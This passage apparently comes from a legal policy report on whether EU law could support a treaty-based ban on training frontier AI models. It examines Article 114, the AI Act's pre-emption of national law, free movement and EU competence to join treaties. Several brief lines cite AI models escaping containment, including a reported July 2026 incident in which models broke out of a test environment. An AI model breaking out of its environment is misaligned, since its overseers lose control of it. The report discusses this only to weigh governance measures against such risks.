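4. Preventing a catastrophe may be the decisive reason for the ban.
5. No more specific treaty article covers the subject.

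#### Would national laws differ?

This is currently the weakest part of the argument. In the firearms case, the CJEU said that Article 114 is available when member states "have taken, or are about to take, divergent measures". The European declarations of autumn 2026 are not legislation, and no member state appears to be close to banning frontier training. An EU ban passed now would rely on something close to the abstract risk that the Court rejected in 2000.

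A treaty could still leave member states with different national laws. A sceptic could object that if all 27 countries promise the same ban, their laws should converge. But governments would still have to decide how to count computing operations, whether fine-tuning an existing model adds to the total, and which research to exempt. They would also legislate at different speeds, and some might not join. The menthol rulings suggest that the Court would accept this as likely divergence.

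The EU has also used its internal-market power to put an international agreement into EU law. In 2008 it amended its firearms directive under that power, partly to carry out a United Nations protocol on the illegal manufacture of and trade in firearms.

#### Would the differences matter to the market?

If Finland banned frontier training and Spain did not, companies could still sell Spanish models in Finland, so the ban alone might not obstruct trade in models. Finland would obstruct that trade if it also banned the sale of models that broke its training rules, which a government worried about their dangers might well do. Finland might also forbid its companies to rent Spanish data centres for large training runs, which would restrict trade in computing services.

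The argument from competition looks stronger. If Finland banned training and Spain did not, a Spanish developer could make a product that its Finnish rival could not legally make. This would distort competition more than the difference in waste costs in *Titanium Dioxide*, and it has little in common with the extra profits of an advertising agency. Companies could also move their training runs to Spain, much as sports events moved to find tobacco sponsors.

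An opponent would reply that Europe has very few frontier developers, so hardly anyone's competitive position is at stake. That might be a problem for a ban with a very high threshold, but a threshold of 10²⁴ operations would affect many more companies. American developers that rent European data centres would also count, since they could choose the country with the weakest law.

A passage in *Tobacco Advertising* supports the opposite conclusion. Producers in countries with strict advertising laws had to compete mainly on price, but the CJEU did not regard this as a distortion, because the restriction applied to every producer in those countries. A wider ban would only have extended the restriction to the whole EU. A developer could likewise argue that a training ban removes a way of competing without making competition fairer. Supporters of a ban would answer that tobacco companies selling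 in one country faced the same advertising rules wherever they were based, but under differing training laws, two developers could sell to the same customers when only one had been free to build the better model.

#### Is there a market left to improve?

A total ban on an activity seems unlikely to improve the market in it. Advocate General Nial Fennelly raised this objection when he advised the Court in *Tobacco Advertising*. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, he concluded that "No benefit for the internal market can result from this comprehensive ban", since it neither removed barriers to trade nor equalised the conditions of competition.

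Much depends on how the Court defines the market. A training ban would nearly abolish the market in privately built frontier models, but the wider market in AI models would survive because companies could still train and sell models below the threshold. The snus ruling supports the wider definition, since the Court considered tobacco products in general.

Lawmakers could strengthen the case by including the kind of clause that the 1998 directive lacked. Under it, no member state could restrict the sale of a model because of its training if that training complied with the EU rules. A company could then sell a model just below the threshold in all 27 countries. The drawback is that more cautious governments could not set stricter limits on such models.

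A company that keeps its model in-house, as in Case B, is harder to bring within a market law. Supporters of a ban could argue that the model still affects competition if it helps the company design better products more cheaply. They could also rely on an exception in *Tobacco Advertising*, which allows provisions that do not remove obstacles to trade if they are necessary to prevent circumvention of those that do. A ban limited to models for sale would be easy to evade. A developer could call its training run internal, use the finished model to produce a smaller one, and sell that.

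This is a good argument, but the Court applied the exception strictly in 2000. The EU institutions had defended the ban on promotional gifts as a way to prevent circumvention, and had defended the breadth of the whole directive on similar grounds. The judges found it "quite clear" that the bans on ashtray and cinema advertising did not qualify. Lawmakers would need evidence that developers turn in-house models into commercial products. Such evidence should not be hard to find, since several large developers use their models internally before release.

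The internal-market power gives the weakest support for a ban in Case D, the defence ministry with its own cluster. The ministry sells nothing and competes with nobody, so banning its training would do little for the market. The national-security clause is a further obstacle.

#### Does the security motive disqualify the ban?

The purpose of an AI development treaty would be to prevent a disaster, and the governments that signed it would say so, probably in its first line. A developer challenging an EU training ban in court would quote them as evidence that the ban was not meant to help companies trade.

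The motive alone would not defeat the law. In the firearms case, the CJEU listed safety among the interests that may be decisive once a law meets the market conditions, and it described the fight against terrorism and serious crime as an objective of general interest. In 2009 it also upheld the legal basis of a directive that made telecoms companies store customers' data to help criminal investigations, because differing national storage duties had created differing costs. It had earlier rejected the internal-market basis for an agreement on handing airline passenger data to the United States. In 2014 the court struck down the data-storage directive, despite its valid legal basis, because it interfered too much with privacy.

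But the legal basis must match the law's predominant aim. The Council of the European Union's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2022) applied this rule to the draft AI Act. Some governments had wondered whether rules affecting police use of AI belonged under the EU's power over police cooperation. The opinion concluded that they did not, because the draft set up a "product safety framework" for the sale and use of a type of software, and none of its stated aims was to ensure public security. Any effect on security was indirect. Article 114 was therefore the correct basis for most of the Act, together with Article 16 TFEU, the data-protection power, for the limits on police use of live facial recognition.

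The opinion supports the case for a training ban in one respect. The lawyers described the draft as a set of rules for the "development, marketing and use" of AI products, so they did not think Article 114 applies only once a product is on sale. They also treated a law's indirect effects as irrelevant to its legal basis. However, they were defending a law that set safety requirements for products to be sold. They wrote before the Act had its chapter on general-purpose models, and a ban on creating a class of models would be much harder to describe as a condition for entering the market.

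Lawmakers would be safer stating in the preamble that the ban aims both to prevent catastrophe and to protect competition, and showing how the two are connected. If they mentioned only competition, the Court would probably still recognise the other aim, because it also reads the preparatory documents. People will accept free trade in AI models only if they trust that no country allows the most dangerous ones, just as the firearms directive linked free movement to mutual confidence about safety. This link between trade and safety is plausible for commercial developers, but it weakens as the ban extends to people who do not intend to sell anything.

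#### Does another article fit better?

Article 114 applies only where the treaties do not provide otherwise. The Council's lawyers read this to mean that a more specific article takes priority if it could support the measure. The most obvious alternative is the environment power, given the history of the microbe rules, and it extends to protecting human health. Data centres use a lot of electricity and water, but a law aimed at that use would regulate resource consumption rather than AI training. The harms feared from frontier models, such as cyberattacks or the loss of human control, do not generally reach people through the natural environment.

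The research provisions mention laboratories and researchers, but they mainly concern funding and cooperation, so they would probably not take precedence over Article 114. The lack of a better article does not prove that Article 114 is sufficient, however. The EU treaties may contain no article that supports a ban of this kind.

### How far can Article 114 stretch?

Legal scholars have complained for years that almost any law can pass the test if lawmakers prepare it carefully. Stephen Weatherill, an EU law professor at Oxford, wrote in 2011 that the Court's rulings had become a "drafting guide". Lawmakers learned from *Tobacco Advertising* which phrases to put in a preamble, and the Court has since seldom annulled an internal-market law for lack of power.

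*The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) describes a similar shift but is less critical of it. It says the AI Act creates a "common regulated market", in which goals such as privacy and non-discrimination are part of the design. If that describes EU law accurately, safety from catastrophic AI could presumably be another such goal. But even a regulated market must involve some trade, so this idea offers little support for banning the training of a model that its owner never intends to sell.

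Hungary's challenge to the European Media Freedom Act, Case C-486/24, has given the Court a chance to set a firmer limit. The 2024 regulation relies on Article 114 and protects, among other things, journalists' sources and the independence of public broadcasters. According to the notice of the action on the Polish legal site Infor.pl, Hungary argues that media services are both cultural and economic, but that the regulation does not really deal with their economic side. If so, the regulation would fall under culture, where the EU has only a supporting role.

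The campaign group Liberties (2026) described the case as pending on 27 January. Cole's (2026) *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Audiovisual Media Services* still listed it in May without an opinion or a judgment. Neither seems to have appeared by early December, and there is no report that Hungary has withdrawn it.

Hungary may withdraw the case, because the government that brought it has lost power. Péter Magyar's ministers took office on 12 May, according to Reuters' *Hungary urges EU parliament to drop lawsuit over funds release* (2026). In November the EU courts closed two other Hungarian cases, about military aid to Ukraine, at Hungary's request, according to *Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по финансированию ВСУ* (2026) from РАПСИ, a Russian legal news agency.

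If the media case reaches judgment, a win for Hungary would weaken the legal case for a training ban, though perhaps less than it first appears. Training frontier models is an expensive industrial activity, and it is clearly economic when a company does it for profit. A strict ruling would more seriously weaken the case for the parts of a ban that covered universities, public laboratories and purely internal models.

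### Would a ban go too far?

Even with a sound legal basis, a training ban must be proportionate, meaning both suitable for its aim and necessary. The Court gives lawmakers wide discretion in technical and politically difficult fields, and normally intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. Lawmakers may also act before the science is settled, as they did when they banned snus.

A developer would argue that a European ban fails the suitability test because it only moves training to America or Asia. Whether that is true depends on which countries the treaty binds, so the treaty's membership could affect whether the EU law is valid.

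Necessity is the harder test. The developer would propose licences, compulsory safety tests or government monitoring instead of a ban. Lawmakers would have to explain why these are not enough, for instance because current tests can't reliably show that a model is safe, or because the model might escape or be stolen before testing was finished. They would also have to justify their choice of threshold, since computing power is only a rough guide to danger and better methods can make a small model as capable as an older, larger one. A rule with a review date and a procedure for changing the limit would be easier to defend than a fixed number.

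Exceptions also help. The firearms law allows national authorities to exempt museums, collectors, target shooters and national defence, under conditions. It also has an exception for states whose conscripts have long kept their military rifles after leaving the army, which in practice means Switzerland. A training law could similarly exempt narrow models and let the joint developer continue working.

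The Commission would normally publish an impact assessment, a study of the problem and possible responses. It did not publish one for the firearms directive, but the Court upheld that law because lawmakers had enough other evidence. Skipping the study for a training ban would still be unwise, since a court would ask why milder measures had failed.

#### Business, property and research

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property and the freedom of scientific research. Lawmakers may limit these rights by law for a legitimate purpose, as long as the limits are proportionate and respect the essence of each right.

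The freedom to conduct a business is the easiest of the relevant rights to limit, and the Court has accepted many restrictions on it. A developer could still train smaller models and sell services based on them. A training ban would badly hurt a developer whose whole business depended on frontier models, but the Court upheld the EU's ban on selling snus outside Sweden despite similar harm to companies that wanted to sell it.

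An opinion of 19 March 2026 by Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general at the Court, suggests that a training ban would not deprive owners of large clusters of their property, though they might argue that it does. Estonia had refused a telecoms company permission to use Huawei equipment in its network. According to Cole's summary, Ćapeta saw this as a limit on the use of property, not a deprivation, but said that such decisions need a specific assessment of the risk and can't rest on general suspicion about a manufacturer. Chips would still be useful for many other purposes under a training ban, so their owners would have a weaker complaint than the Estonian company. The requirement for a specific risk assessment could matter more, although lawmakers setting a general rule have more freedom than an authority deciding one company's case.

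Research deserves more care because the Charter says that scientific research shall be free of constraint. A ban aimed at giant companies would rarely affect university scientists in practice, though they could fairly ask why it should apply to them. If each H100 chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, a department with 16 of them would need roughly five years of continuous computing to reach 10²⁴ operations. The duty to declare the cluster and accept inspections would affect the department much sooner, so the declaration rules may need more careful drafting than the ban itself to protect academic freedom.

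#### Could member states do it themselves?

Subsidiarity is unlikely to stop an EU training ban, because developers could easily move between countries with different rules. In its 2016 tobacco rulings, the Court upheld the directive even though governments could protect health on their own, because the directive also aimed to improve the market across the EU. The Court appears never to have annulled a law for breach of subsidiarity alone.

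National parliaments also have a political check. If parliaments holding a third of the available votes object within eight weeks, the Commission must review its proposal, though it may keep it unchanged. This has happened only three times, and the Commission dropped the proposal in one of those cases.

### Fallback powers

If Article 114 turned out to be too weak, the EU would have to look elsewhere in the treaties. Export controls and criminal penalties could support a training ban, but they would be poor substitutes for one. The other candidates are these:

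| Power | How the EU adopts a measure | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 352, the flexibility clause | Unanimity in the Council and Parliament's consent | Ban training if an EU objective requires it and no other article gives the power | Pursue foreign and security policy aims, or harmonise laws where the treaties forbid it |
| Article 173, industry | Qualified majority and Parliament's approval | Help European AI companies adapt to a ban | Harmonise national laws, and so impose the ban |
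| Articles 179 to 188, research | Mostly qualified majority; Parliament's role varies | Fund safety research, refuse grants for forbidden training, help to set up a joint laboratory | Stop research that member states or companies pay for themselves |
| Article 122, economic emergencies | Qualified majority in the Council, without Parliament's approval | Perhaps pause some training during a severe economic crisis | Create a permanent ban for general safety reasons |

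Article 352 is the only one of these that could plausibly support a permanent ban. It applies when the EU has an objective but the treaties give it no specific power to act. Every government would have a veto, and Germany's could not vote in favour until its parliament had passed a law allowing it to. Unanimity might be possible if all 27 governments had already agreed to the treaty.

The clause also can't be used to pursue the aims of the common foreign and security policy, so governments that presented the ban mainly as arms control would give a challenger an argument against this legal basis as well. It can't extend the EU's powers beyond the general framework of the EU treaties either, which was one of the Court's reasons in its 1996 opinion on the European Convention on Human Rights.

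The research power would be more useful for the treaty's other part, the joint developer. Under Article 187 the EU can set up joint undertakings, partnerships that pool public and private money, and it already uses one to buy supercomputers. A similar body might hold Europe's share in an international laboratory. This would let the EU take part in authorised training but would not give it the power to stop others from training.

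Article 122 is the fastest route. The Council used it in 2022 to make energy companies hand over part of their windfall profits after Russia cut gas supplies. It might support a pause of a few months if an AI incident had shut down payment systems across Europe. Without similar economic disruption, the legal argument would be weak and Parliament would have good reason to challenge it. In 2025 Parliament sued the Council for using the same article to set up 150 billion euros of defence loans without Parliament's approval.

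## Could a member state ban frontier training on its own?

A government that did not want to wait for the EU to negotiate a ban on frontier training could propose a national ban to its own parliament, unless the AI Act has already pre-empted national law on the subject.

### How EU law displaces national law

The *Protocol (No 25) on the Exercise of Shared Competence* limits pre-emption to the elements that an EU law governs. An EU law on car brakes, for instance, does not stop member states from setting their own speed limits.

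A member state's freedom to act also depends on how completely EU law regulates the matter. Some EU laws set only a minimum standard, which member states may exceed. Others harmonise a matter fully, so member states may set neither stricter nor looser rules. Companies can then sell a compliant product in all 27 countries, and national courts must set aside stricter national rules. A single law can do both, as with the EU's tobacco directive, which fixes the size of health warnings but lets countries require plain packaging.

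For the most part, the AI Act fully harmonises the rules for companies that build and sell AI systems. Under Recital 1, a member state may restrict the "development, marketing and use" of such systems only where the Act expressly allows it.

*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* (2026), an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that the Act's main effect is probably to displace national rules. The Act occupies nearly all the policy space for AI systems but places substantive obligations on only a fraction of them. For example, it requires very little of software that recommends films, yet on this view a member state could no longer require a licence for it. The article does not object to harmonisation as such, but says the debate should recognise that the Act's real purpose is to stop the market from fragmenting.

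A developer could extend this argument to training. If the EU has regulated the whole subject and set no limit on the size of a training run, member states are not allowed to set one either.

In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, Gill-Pedro (2025) reads the harmonisation more narrowly. He agrees that the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers, the companies that develop and market AI. But he argues that it sets only a minimum for public bodies' assessments of how a high-risk system would affect people's rights. A public body may assess more than the Act requires, or decide not to use the system at all, and the provider cannot challenge that decision under the EU's free-movement rules. On this reading, a government could probably keep frontier models out of its own offices. Developers would lose a customer but could still train the models.

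### Does the Act leave training to the member states?

A national ban on selling frontier models would almost certainly conflict with the AI Act. If Finland banned the sale of every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a developer that had met its duties under the Act could ask a Finnish court to set the ban aside. A ban on using chatbots built on such models would face the same objection, because the Act also harmonises the use of AI systems.

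A ban on training is different because the development exclusion keeps most work before release outside the Act. The Act's list of subjects, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, supports this reading. It covers the marketing, putting into service and use of AI systems, but only the placing on the market of general-purpose models. A developer challenging a ban could cite the word "development" in Recital 1, but the recital refers to systems, not models, and a recital cannot widen the articles.

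Excluding an activity from an EU law does not necessarily mean that lawmakers wanted it to be unregulated in every member state. The Court of Justice of the European Union's 2018 *Judgment of the Court C-528/16* rejected that kind of argument in a case about plant breeding. The EU directive on genetically modified organisms excludes plants bred by certain older methods of causing mutations. The court held that member states could still regulate those plants, as long as they respected the rules on free movement of goods, and that the exclusion gave no one a right to grow or sell them freely. By the same reasoning, Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts developers from the Act but not from national law.

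The best precedent for a developer challenging such a ban is an Italian case about genetically modified maize, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2012). The seed company Pioneer wanted to grow a variety that the EU had authorised for use and sale. Italy refused to consider Pioneer's application until the regions had adopted rules to keep genetically modified crops apart from others. The Court held that Italy could not require its own authorisation on health or environmental grounds, because the EU procedure had already dealt with those risks. It also held that Italy could not impose a general ban while the regional rules were pending.

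But no EU body authorises training runs. The maize ban also stopped farmers from using an EU-approved product, whereas a training ban applies before a product exists. The plant-breeding case therefore seems the closer precedent, though no court has applied either case to AI.

The Commission's guidelines complicate the member state's position in Case A, where a company trains a model to sell, because they apply the duties for general-purpose models from the start of pre-training. If the guidelines are right, the Act governs part of the training process, and a developer could argue that lawmakers chose risk assessment over a ban. The member state would answer that requiring a developer to assess the risks of a training run does not give it permission to carry out the run. The state probably has the better argument, but its position is safer in Case B, where the company never releases its model.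 A national ban could also be especially useful in Case B, because an EU ban would be harder to defend there than in Case A.

#### Would a training ban defeat the Act's purpose?

The duty of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) TEU bars a member state from undermining the aims of an EU law, even outside the area that the law governs. The AI Act is meant to support innovation and the free movement of AI, and a developer would argue that a training ban defeats both aims.

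One weakness of the innovation argument, as Gill-Pedro points out, is that promoting a technology is industrial policy, where the EU may support member states but may not harmonise their laws. It would be odd if a general aim of supporting innovation had the effect of harmonising them anyway. Gill-Pedro does expect the aim to make courts stricter with national measures that hinder AI, but he is discussing measures against systems on the market. Recital 25 also states that the Act should not undermine research and development, but this mainly explains why the Act itself exempts them.

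The free-movement argument is even weaker if the state bans only training. Finnish customers could still buy models from any country, and Finnish companies could still sell the smaller models they were allowed to make.

The Act expressly permits stricter national rules on some subjects. For example, member states may give workers more protection when employers use AI systems, and may set tighter limits on the use of remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. A developer could argue that lawmakers would have written a similar clause for training if they had wanted to allow national bans. But those clauses were necessary because the Act covers the use of AI systems, and lawmakers had less reason to write one for an activity they had excluded.

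### The right to trade and set up across borders

Even if the AI Act does not rule out a national ban, the ban must still comply with the EU treaties' rules on free movement. Article 49 TFEU protects the freedom of establishment, which lets a company from one member state set up in another. Article 56 protects the freedom to provide and receive services across borders. An American developer can rely on the freedom of establishment through a subsidiary in Ireland, because the right belongs to companies formed and based in the EU.

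These rules don't apply when everything happens within one country, such as when a Finnish company trains on its own Finnish cluster for Finnish customers. They would apply if a German developer wanted to build or rent a cluster in Finland. A flat ban would restrict both freedoms, so Finland would have to justify it.

The free movement of goods seems a smaller obstacle, judging by a later case in which an Italian farmer planted the type of maize that Pioneer had wanted to grow. By then, EU law let member states ban its cultivation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified* (2026) reports that Italy's ban did not infringe the free movement of goods, because companies could still import products containing the maize and consumers could still buy them. A training ban that did not restrict the sale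 of models would have a similar effect.

The EU treaties allow restrictions on services and establishment for reasons of public policy, public security or public health. If a restriction does not discriminate, other important public interests can also justify it. In *Omega* (2004), the Court of Justice upheld a German ban on laser games that simulated killing, although a British company supplied the equipment and know-how and other countries allowed the games. A member state may therefore take a stricter view than its neighbours, but it must show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to society. It may act before the science is settled, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. Finland, for example, could cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, but it would still have to explain why a ban on training was the right response.

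Two cases about hemp illustrate how a developer might reply. Sweden argued that its ban on growing hemp protected public health. According to Altius' *CJEU C-793/22 Biohemp*, the Court was not convinced, because EU farm subsidies were already limited to varieties with very little THC, the intoxicating substance in cannabis. In a later case on Romania's ban on growing hemp indoors in water, the Court said that such a ban conflicts with EU agricultural law unless it serves a general interest and is proportionate. It left most of that assessment to Romania.

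A developer could likewise argue that the AI Act's systemic-risk duties already deal with the danger. The comparison is imperfect because the hemp rules limited how strong the plant could be, and the AI Act sets no such limit on a model's capabilities.

A ban must not covertly target foreign companies either. In its *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union found no justification for a Hungarian fee on certain building materials that mainly affected companies with owners in other member states. A training threshold that applied only to foreign-owned clusters, with a national champion just below it, would look equally suspicious.

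A stricter rule applies to cloud computing. Under the EU's e-commerce directive, an online service generally follows the law of the country where its provider is established. Another member state may restrict the service for reasons such as public security, but the Court held in *Google Ireland* (2023) that such a restriction must target a particular service, not a whole category. Finland might therefore be able to act against one Swedish data-centre company, but not pass a general law against all Swedish data-centre companies.

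### Notifying the ban in advance

Directive 2015/1535 requires member states to send draft technical rules to the Commission and normally wait three months before adopting them. It covers laws that prohibit making a product or providing an online service. A ban on renting out computing power for frontier training could easily qualify. It is less clear whether a ban on in-house training would qualify, since that depends partly on whether a trained model is a "product".

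A careful government would notify the European Commission of the bill anyway. In *CIA Security* (1996), the Court held that national courts may not enforce a technical rule against anyone if the state failed to notify it. A developer caught training a banned model could therefore escape punishment if the government had skipped this step.

Objections from the Commission or another member state can extend the wait to four months for rules on services and six for rules on products. The wait is generally a year if the Commission has already proposed EU legislation on the matter or, for rules on products, has announced that it intends to. A state can skip the wait in an emergency, but only if the danger is serious and could not have been foreseen, which would be hard to claim after years of public warnings about AI. The directive also exempts laws that carry out international agreements leading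 to common technical specifications or service rules across the EU. An AI development treaty might meet that condition if it set one method for counting training operations.

### The exception for stricter national rules

If a court decided that the AI Act pre-empted a training ban, the state could try to use the exceptions in Article 114(4) to (10) TFEU. The rules for old laws differ sharply from those for new ones.

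Under paragraph 4, a state may keep a stricter law that it already had when the EU harmonised the matter, for reasons that include public security. Denmark kept its strict limits on nitrites in meat this way, after the Court annulled the Commission's refusal in 2003. But no member state had a frontier training ban when the EU adopted the AI Act.

Paragraph 5 covers new laws and is much narrower. The state needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and the problem must be specific to that state and have arisen after the EU law was adopted. Public security is not a valid ground. The Commission rejected Upper Austria's attempt to ban genetically modified crops under this test, and the Court upheld the refusal in 2007. A government worried about loss of control over AI would also fail, because that danger is neither mainly environmental nor specific to one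 country.

In both cases the Commission has six months to decide, which it can sometimes extend by another six. If it doesn't decide in time, the national law is treated as approved. If it approves a national law, it must immediately consider changing the EU law. Paragraph 8 also requires it to consider a change when a state reports a specific public-health problem. Paragraph 9 lets the Commission or another state take suspected misuse of these exceptions directly to the Court.

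Paragraph 10 provides for safeguard clauses, which let states take temporary measures under EU supervision. The AI Act has such procedures for dangerous AI systems, but they mainly concern systems already on the market or in service, when it is too late to stop their training.

### If Finland bans training and Sweden does not

Suppose Finland bans training above 10²⁵ operations and Sweden does not. A Helsinki company had planned a training run just over the limit, which would take about a month on 10,000 H100 chips. It rents a cluster of about that size in northern Sweden. The engineers stay in Helsinki and send their data and instructions over the network. Finland loses the data-centre business, but Europe has as many frontier training runs as before.

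Finland could then forbid its companies to order such runs abroad. That would restrict their right to buy services in Sweden, and Finland would have to justify the restriction separately. A company could also move the project to a Swedish subsidiary. Since *Centros* (1999), the Court has accepted that a business may set up in a member state because that state's company law is more lenient, and the company would argue that the same applies to AI law.

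Finland's last option would be to ban the sale of models trained in Sweden, but this would conflict with the AI Act. The Helsinki company could therefore train a model in Sweden and sell it in Finland, despite Finland's training ban.

This also weakens Finland's defence in court. A national restriction has to pursue its aim consistently, and a developer would say that the ban only moves the danger across the border. Finland could answer that EU law stops it from closing the gap, and that a ban at least prevents theft or escape from clusters on its own territory. The second point is true, but the added protection is modest because a model that escapes in Sweden can reach Finnish computers just as easily.

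However, a Finnish ban would create an actual difference between national laws, which the case for an EU ban under Article 114 currently lacks. The Finnish company's moving costs would also be evidence of distorted competition. Lawmakers had less evidence when they passed the AI Act. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 3*, some member states had "explored" national rules, and diverging rules might fragment the market. A Finnish ban in force would be much stronger evidence, and even a notified draft would help show that national laws were about to diverge.

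If Finland banned frontier training on its own, the EU could then extend the ban to all 27 countries, or it could guarantee every developer the right to train under common safety rules. Either would remove the difference between Finland's law and other member states' laws, and a qualified majority could outvote Finland.

The EU could also let each country decide whether to ban frontier training, as it did for genetically modified crops in 2015. Geraci's *The Regionalisation of the EU Single Food Market* describes that system as allowing national bans for political, social or economic reasons without new scientific evidence. But Italy needed no specific justification for its maize ban because the company holding the EU authorisation had not objected within 30 days. AI developers would be much more likely to object. Training could also still move to countries that allowed it.

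If the EU adopted a law giving a common right to train frontier models, Finland could ask to keep its ban under Article 114(4), because the ban would predate that law. A state that had waited for the EU to act would not have that option.

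## Who could join the treaty: the EU, its members or both?

The EU treaties have separate rules on international commitments, which can stop a member state from signing a treaty on a subject where it can still pass its own laws. Finland, for example, might be allowed to ban frontier training at home but not to promise other countries that it will. Depending on how the rules apply, the EU could join an AI development treaty alone, the member states could join without it, or both could join through a mixed agreement.

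### When the EU may join, and when only it may

Article 216(1) TFEU lets the EU conclude an international agreement in four situations:

- the EU treaties expressly provide for one, as they do for trade;
- an agreement is necessary to achieve an objective of the EU treaties within the EU's policies;
- a binding EU act provides for one;
- an agreement is likely to affect common rules or alter their scope.

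"Common rules" are laws that the EU has already passed. If Article 114 can support a training ban inside the EU, necessity would probably justify the treaty as well, since an agreement with other countries would stop developers from moving there. If Article 114 cannot support the ban, it cannot support the treaty either, because the EU needs a legal basis both to pass a law and to conclude a treaty.

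Under Article 3(2) TFEU, the EU has exclusive competence to conclude an agreement if an EU legislative act provides for it, if the EU needs it to exercise its internal competence, or "in so far as" it may affect common rules or alter their scope. The wording is confusingly close to that of Article 216, but Article 3(2) requires a stronger need. The ground based on need comes from Opinion 1/76, which concerned a plan to take surplus barges off the Rhine. The plan could not work without Switzerland, whose barges also used the river.

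Supporters of EU-only membership could make the same argument about frontier training, because a ban without the United States would achieve little. But in the *Open Skies* cases (2002), about air transport agreements with the United States, the Court of Justice limited this argument to aims that the EU cannot achieve through its own rules. The EU could pass its own training ban, even if some developers left. The argument about common rules is therefore more promising.

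Under Article 218 TFEU, the Council authorises negotiations, the Commission usually conducts them, and the Council then decides on signature and on conclusion, the EU's equivalent of ratification. Once the EU concludes an agreement, Article 216(2) makes it binding on the member states too, including any that voted against it. Before then, a member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court for an opinion on whether the EU has the competence to join. An opinion can take well over a year, but seeking one is safer than risking a lawsuit after other countries have ratified.

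### How the rule on common rules developed

The rule comes from the Court's 1971 ERTA ruling (Case 22/70), named after an agreement on lorry drivers' working hours that European governments were negotiating in the 1960s. In 1969 the European Community passed its own regulation on the subject, and the Commission argued that the governments could no longer conclude the agreement themselves. The Court accepted the principle that once the Community has adopted common rules, member states may not make commitments to other countries that affect those rules, whether individually or together. The Commission still lost, because the negotiations had begun years before the regulation and changing the negotiators so late might have endangered the agreement.

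In Case C-114/12 (2014) the Court applied the rule to a planned convention on broadcasters' rights. The Council and the national governments had decided to negotiate it jointly, partly because it might create rights that EU law did not yet contain. The Court annulled their decision. It held that a treaty can affect common rules without contradicting or fully overlapping with them, as long as it falls within an area they already cover "to a large extent".

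The same judgment explains why a member state may be free to pass a law on a subject but not to sign a treaty on it. Under Protocol 25, an EU law stops member states from legislating only on the elements it governs, but the Court said that the protocol does not limit the EU's exclusive competence under Article 3(2). For treaties, the Court compares the whole area a treaty covers with the whole area EU rules cover, and these areas are usually wider than individual elements.

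Opinion 3/15 (2017), on the Marrakesh Treaty, went a little further. The treaty requires countries to allow copies of books in formats that blind people can read. EU law already allowed member states to make this exception to copyright but did not require it. The Court held that only the EU could conclude the treaty, because the treaty would take away a choice that member states had within a framework of EU law.

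The test that emerges from these rulings has five steps:

1. Work out which area the treaty covers, from its obligations and not just its title.
2. Find the EU laws in force in that area, and any changes to them that are already foreseeable.
3. Ask whether those laws cover the area to a large extent.
4. Ask whether the treaty could affect the laws' meaning, scope or effectiveness, for instance by making an optional rule compulsory.
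5. If it could, the EU has exclusive competence. If not, competence is normally shared, provided that the EU has any competence at all.

The Court requires a specific analysis in each case. In Opinion 2/15 (2017), on a trade agreement with Singapore, it added that articles of the EU treaties do not themselves count as common rules. So the EU cannot claim exclusive competence over frontier training merely because Article 114 might allow it to legislate one day.

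The Commission lost a 2018 case about marine reserves in the Antarctic. The Court found that the Commission had not shown that EU rules already covered the area of law involved to a large extent, so the EU and its members had to act together.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The closest precedent for an AI development treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which was the first binding international treaty on AI and opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, but its 46 members include every EU country.

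The Council of Europe's convention on AI (2024) requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by giving people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights. Its only mention of bans is a requirement that each party assess whether certain *uses* of AI need a moratorium or a ban, and a party may conclude that none do.

The convention's exclusions resemble those of the AI Act. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law. It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence. The convention would therefore hardly apply to frontier training by a company, and not at all to training by a defence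 ministry.

#### The dispute over who should sign

The convention is open to both the EU and individual countries, so its text does not settle who should sign for Europe. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (June 2024) called for the EU to sign alone. The Commission reasoned that the convention had the same scope as the AI Act, including the exemptions for research, national security and defence. It concluded that joining the convention could affect common EU rules, which made the EU's competence exclusive.

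Many governments disagreed. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU's signature of world's first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock* that by early July the two sides were in open conflict over competence, and that most member states doubted the EU could sign in September. The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2024) shows that member states' ambassadors put a revised compromise to a written vote on 24 July. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2024) shows that the vote closed on 28 August, eight days before the signing ceremony, with 24 governments in favour and three abstaining.

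Portugal and France attached statements to the result. Portugal said that the subjects excluded from the AI Act were still a shared competence and did not fall under Article 3(2). It also pointed out that the convention's national-security exclusion was incomplete, because even excluded activities had to respect human-rights law. On that view, the EU was making commitments in a field over which its members had never given it power.

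France was more concerned with votes in the convention's Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret the convention and consider amendments. France wanted the EU to have 27 votes, one for each member state. If the EU could not get them, France wanted the member states to join as well. The Commission promised to seek the 27 votes, but said only that it would consider other options if it failed.

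#### Decision 2026/1080

By June 2025 the European Commission had accepted France's fallback. Its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) included a recital that the Commission should propose letting the member states join if the EU did not get its 27 votes. Parliament consented to the convention on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The Council approved it on 21 April.

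The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) rests on Article 114, like most of the AI Act. The Council found that the convention and the Act "coincide to a large extent" in the people and subjects they cover and in their main rules. It also listed other EU laws in the same area, including those on data protection, discrimination and product safety. It concluded that the EU had exclusive competence and that only the EU should become a party. The convention is to be carried out in the EU only through the AI Act and other EU law.

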